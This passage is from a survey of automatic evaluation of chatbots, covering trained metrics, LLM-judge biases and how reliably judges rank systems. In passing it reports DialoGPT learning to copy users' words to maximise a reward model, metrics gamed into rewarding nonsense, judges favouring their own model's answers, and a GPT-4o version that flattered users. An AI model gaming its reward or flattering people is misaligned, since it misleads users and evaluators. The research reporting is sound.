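USR's overall score was lower for the template than for people's replies, but much higher for copies. Only ATT gave copies a low score. The scores for people's replies may contain an error. On two of the three collections, their averages are identical to those of a retrieval bot on five of the six metrics, so either the bot retrieved the replies people had written or someone copied the numbers. The main result does not depend on this, because the same question about a car is not an acceptable reply to everything.

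The same study shows that a good correlation with ratings does not prevent this. USR's relevance part was among the metrics that agreed best with people, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.61, yet it gave a nearly perfect score to a copy of the user's words. The correlations were measured on replies from ordinary chatbots and people, few of which are copies. The metric had learned to reject replies from other conversations, and a copy of the user's words stays on topic. DialoGPT had also learned to copy when its developers trained it with rewards from their backward model.

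Few researchers train a chatbot this intensively on a metric, but trying 50 versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest score also optimizes for the metric, to a lesser degree.

### How a language model gives a verdict

An LLM judge needs no training for the job. The prompt contains the conversation, a description of what to look for, and instructions to answer in a fixed form, so that a program can extract the verdict. The verdict is either a score on a scale such as 0 to 10 or the name of the preferred one of two replies or conversations. The prompt can also include instructions to write a summary or some reasoning before the verdict.

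Reasoning does not always make a judge more accurate. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of whether answers to test questions were correct. Thirteen could answer either with a single word or after reasoning. On math problems, eight of the thirteen were more accurate with the single word. On general knowledge and common sense, eight were more accurate after reasoning.

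LLM judges have several known biases, including one toward the order of presentation. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) gave four models pairs of conversations to judge, and two of them picked whichever came first about 90% of the time. The usual precaution is to present every pair in both orders, which exposes the bias because a judge that always picks the first conversation is then right exactly half the time. One of the two models, Phi-4-Multimodal, scored 50.0% in every such test.

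Judges also tend to favor longer answers, and this bias is harder to detect because length is sometimes a real sign of quality. Züfle and colleagues found that always choosing the longer of two transcripts picked the better conversation 61% of the time in one collection, so a judge biased toward length would look competent there.

A third bias is a preference for a model's own style. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a common test of assistants, and then had each of the five score all the answers from 1 to 10:

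| Answers by | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

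Qwen rated itself level with Gemini at the top, while every other judge ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues read this as a sign of self-preference. But Qwen gave all five models nearly the same score, between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell them apart. GPT-5.2 is a clearer case because it was the only judge that ranked GPT-5.2 first, by almost half a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini the highest score and did not favor itself here.

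### Judging conversations in 2026

Much of the evidence for LLM judges comes from single answers to questions, but Züfle and colleagues tested such judges on CANDOR, which contains 1,656 recorded conversations of at least 25 minutes between strangers. After each conversation, the speakers answered survey questions about how much they enjoyed it and how well it went, and their answers were combined into a success score between 0 and 1. Four open models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, scored the recordings or the transcripts.

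The highest correlation between a judge and the speakers was 0.32, from Phi-4-Multimodal with audio. This slightly overstates the judges' performance, since Züfle and colleagues report the best of several prompts for each model. When one conversation came from the 91 most successful and the other from the 35 least successful, the better judges scored the successful one higher more than 90% of the time. On 1,000 less extreme pairs, they were right at most 66% of the time, hardly better than the rule about length.

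The judges may not be the only cause of these poor results, because the speakers rated their own experience, which an outsider does not have access to. When Finch and Choi compared one expert's ratings with those of the people who had talked to the bot, agreement was barely better than chance. Züfle and colleagues did not have outside people rate the CANDOR conversations, so nobody knows how well a human judge would have done.

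Their second test did include this comparison. They collected 200 phone calls in which a person booked or changed a flight with one of four commercial voice assistants or with a human agent. Raters compared calls about the same booking, and Züfle and colleagues checked how often a judge picked the same call as the majority:

| Judge | Which agent did the task better | Which sounded more human |
|---|---|---|
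| Another person | 84% | 87% |
| Rule: choose the shorter call | 65% | 60% |
| Best LLM judge on each question | 65% | 67% |
| Worst LLM judge on each question | 38% | 38% |

No model judged nearly as well as a human rater, and the best did about as well as the rule. The worst, Qwen3-Omni-30B with audio, did worse than chance. A bias toward longer conversations could explain this. Longer conversations between strangers were usually better, but longer calls about a flight were usually worse, so a judge that always chose the longer call would have been right about 35% of the time on the first question.

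Züfle and colleagues also found that judges, like crowd workers, use the scale differently. They suggest running every new judge on the same 32 CANDOR conversations, standardizing its scores as Ji and colleagues did with workers' ratings, and converting the result to people's average and spread:

adjusted score = people's average + people's standard deviation × (score − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation

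On these conversations, people's scores average 0.785 with a standard deviation of 0.094. Each judge's scores are rescaled to match, so if they average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a 6 becomes 0.88. The rescaling removed most of the difference between judges' scales, including on the phone calls, which were not used to set it. It cannot make a judge more accurate, because it leaves the order of the judge's scores unchanged.

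These results concern fairly small models. A stronger one did much better on narrower questions. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had pairs of speech models that can listen and talk at the same time act out 7,560 one-minute scenes, such as a doctor talking to a patient or two speakers agreeing on a restaurant. Claude Opus 5 then read each transcript, with the speakers' names removed, and answered closed questions, such as whether a speaker had kept to its role (yes, partly or no) or which restaurant the pair had chosen.

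To see how much the results depended on the judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repeat every judgment. For each pairing of model and partner, the two judges' average scores differed by a mean of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both judges ranked the models in the same order. Single verdicts were less consistent, and the judges disagreed in about one case in seven on whether a speaker in the first set of scenes had kept to its role. Both judges come from the same company, so they may share biases that this comparison would miss.

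Five human experts then watched 100 of the conversations and judged 140 speakers on the role question. Opus 5's judgments matched the expert majority for 89% of the speakers and Sonnet 5's for 85%, while the experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time. These figures do not quite show that either model judges as well as an expert, because a majority of five is less erratic than one person and so easier to agree with. Comparing each expert with the majority of the other four would have been fairer.

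The two studies probably contrast because Opus 5 is far more capable than the models Züfle and colleagues used, and because whether a model playing a doctor stayed in that role is a much clearer question than whether a conversation was a success. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scores miss how naturally a speaker converses. A model can keep to its role by ignoring everything its partner says. They leave open how to measure conversational skill, the problem that the designers of SSA and ACUTE-Eval faced in 2019 and 2020.

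### Can such a judge rank strong systems?

In Kim and colleagues' study, an average error of 0.04 did not matter because the models were far apart. The three models kept to their roles in 29%, 59% and 83% of cases when the partner kept changing the subject. An error of that size could hide the difference between two models at 80% and 82%.

Zhu and colleagues analyzed this problem for MT-Bench. They treat the average verdict of a panel of J judges as the standard and ask how far a model's average score could stray from it. If K of the judges score m answers to each of n questions, the variance of that average is

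question variance / n + answer variance / (n × m) + noise / (n × m × K) + (judge variance / K) × (J − K) / (J − 1)

For GPT-5.2 the four variances are 0.634, 0.076, 0.564 and 0.339. With 80 questions, one answer to each and one judge out of five, the first three terms add up to 0.016 and the last is 0.339, so the choice of judge accounts for about 96% of the total. Ten times as many questions would shrink the first three terms to a tenth but would not change the last, which only more judges can reduce.

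Much of that variance is harmless for a ranking. Gemini gave high scores to nearly every model, and a generous judge who scores all the competitors need not change their order. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested the ranking directly. They repeatedly drew samples of five verdicts per question and checked whether the winner was the same as the panel's:

| Who gave the five verdicts | Different winner from the panel's |
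|---|---|
| One judge | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on the same answer | 27% |
| Each judge in turn, on a different answer | 20% |

A single judge thus picked a different winner about half the time. The top three models were only 0.14 points apart on a ten-point scale, so most of these changes probably swapped models that were almost equally good, but comparisons of the strongest systems usually involve such small gaps. The panel methods also had an advantage because the same five judges set the standard. The table would not show a mistake that all five shared.

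A second test used simulated therapy sessions scored with detailed instructions. A single judge changed the winner in only 20% of samples, and the panel methods never did. The models were further apart on this test, and the instructions may have reduced the influence of the judges' own preferences.

A judge's performance on one task is also a poor guide to its performance on another. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 was the most accurate at deciding whether answers were correct (89.6%), but ranked ninth at scoring the MT-Bench conversations. Its scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the reference scores, against 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length. The reference scores came from two much larger models, so a high correlation shows only that a small judge scores conversations much as larger ones do.

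The trained metrics of 2020 had the same difficulty. USR distinguished people from a weak network but failed to distinguish between two better systems. An agreement figure therefore means little unless readers know the range of systems it was computed on, and a judge used to compare two strong chatbots needs to be tested on chatbots that are about equally strong.

### Is agreement with ratings the right target?

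All these studies check an automatic judge by its agreement with human ratings or, failing that, with other models. But Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that correlation with ratings "may not be sufficient" as a test. Their report came out of a 2021 meeting of specialists, which the US National Science Foundation funded.

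One of their reasons is that the ratings are unreliable. Many studies have too few raters and do not clearly define what people should rate. Unreliable ratings also limit the correlation that any metric can reach. If half of the variation in the ratings is random error, a metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with them at only about 0.71, the square root of one half. A metric with a higher correlation would have to be predicting the raters' errors.

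Another reason is that people have legitimate disagreements. One user may value wit and another accuracy, so an average rating may match nobody's view. Mehri and colleagues suggest scoring qualities such as relevance, consistency and interest separately, then weighting them by the system's purpose. FED and USR score qualities separately. Their report also mentions metrics fitted to one person's preferences.

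A low correlation can also mean that the metric measures something the raters were not judging. The correlation alone does not show which explanation is right, or where the metric's scores differ from the raters'.

Mehri and colleagues still list a stronger correlation with human ratings as a goal, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that correlation leads to wrong conclusions about which metric is better. But they want further tests beside it. One is whether a metric ranks several replies to the same context in the same order as people do, since people are more consistent when they compare replies than when they score them. Another is whether someone can game the metric. For this they cite an experiment by Deriu and colleagues, which is the strongest evidence for their position because it found that some metrics with respectable correlations gave top marks to nonsense.

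Their most radical suggestion is to look beyond opinions of a conversation and measure its effects. Researchers can judge a tutoring program by how much students' test scores improve, and a recommendation program by how often people follow its advice. For a chatbot with no task, the nearest equivalent is whether people come back, which XiaoIce's developers measured. This measure can also mislead. Users responded well to a new GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test, although the model was flattering them.
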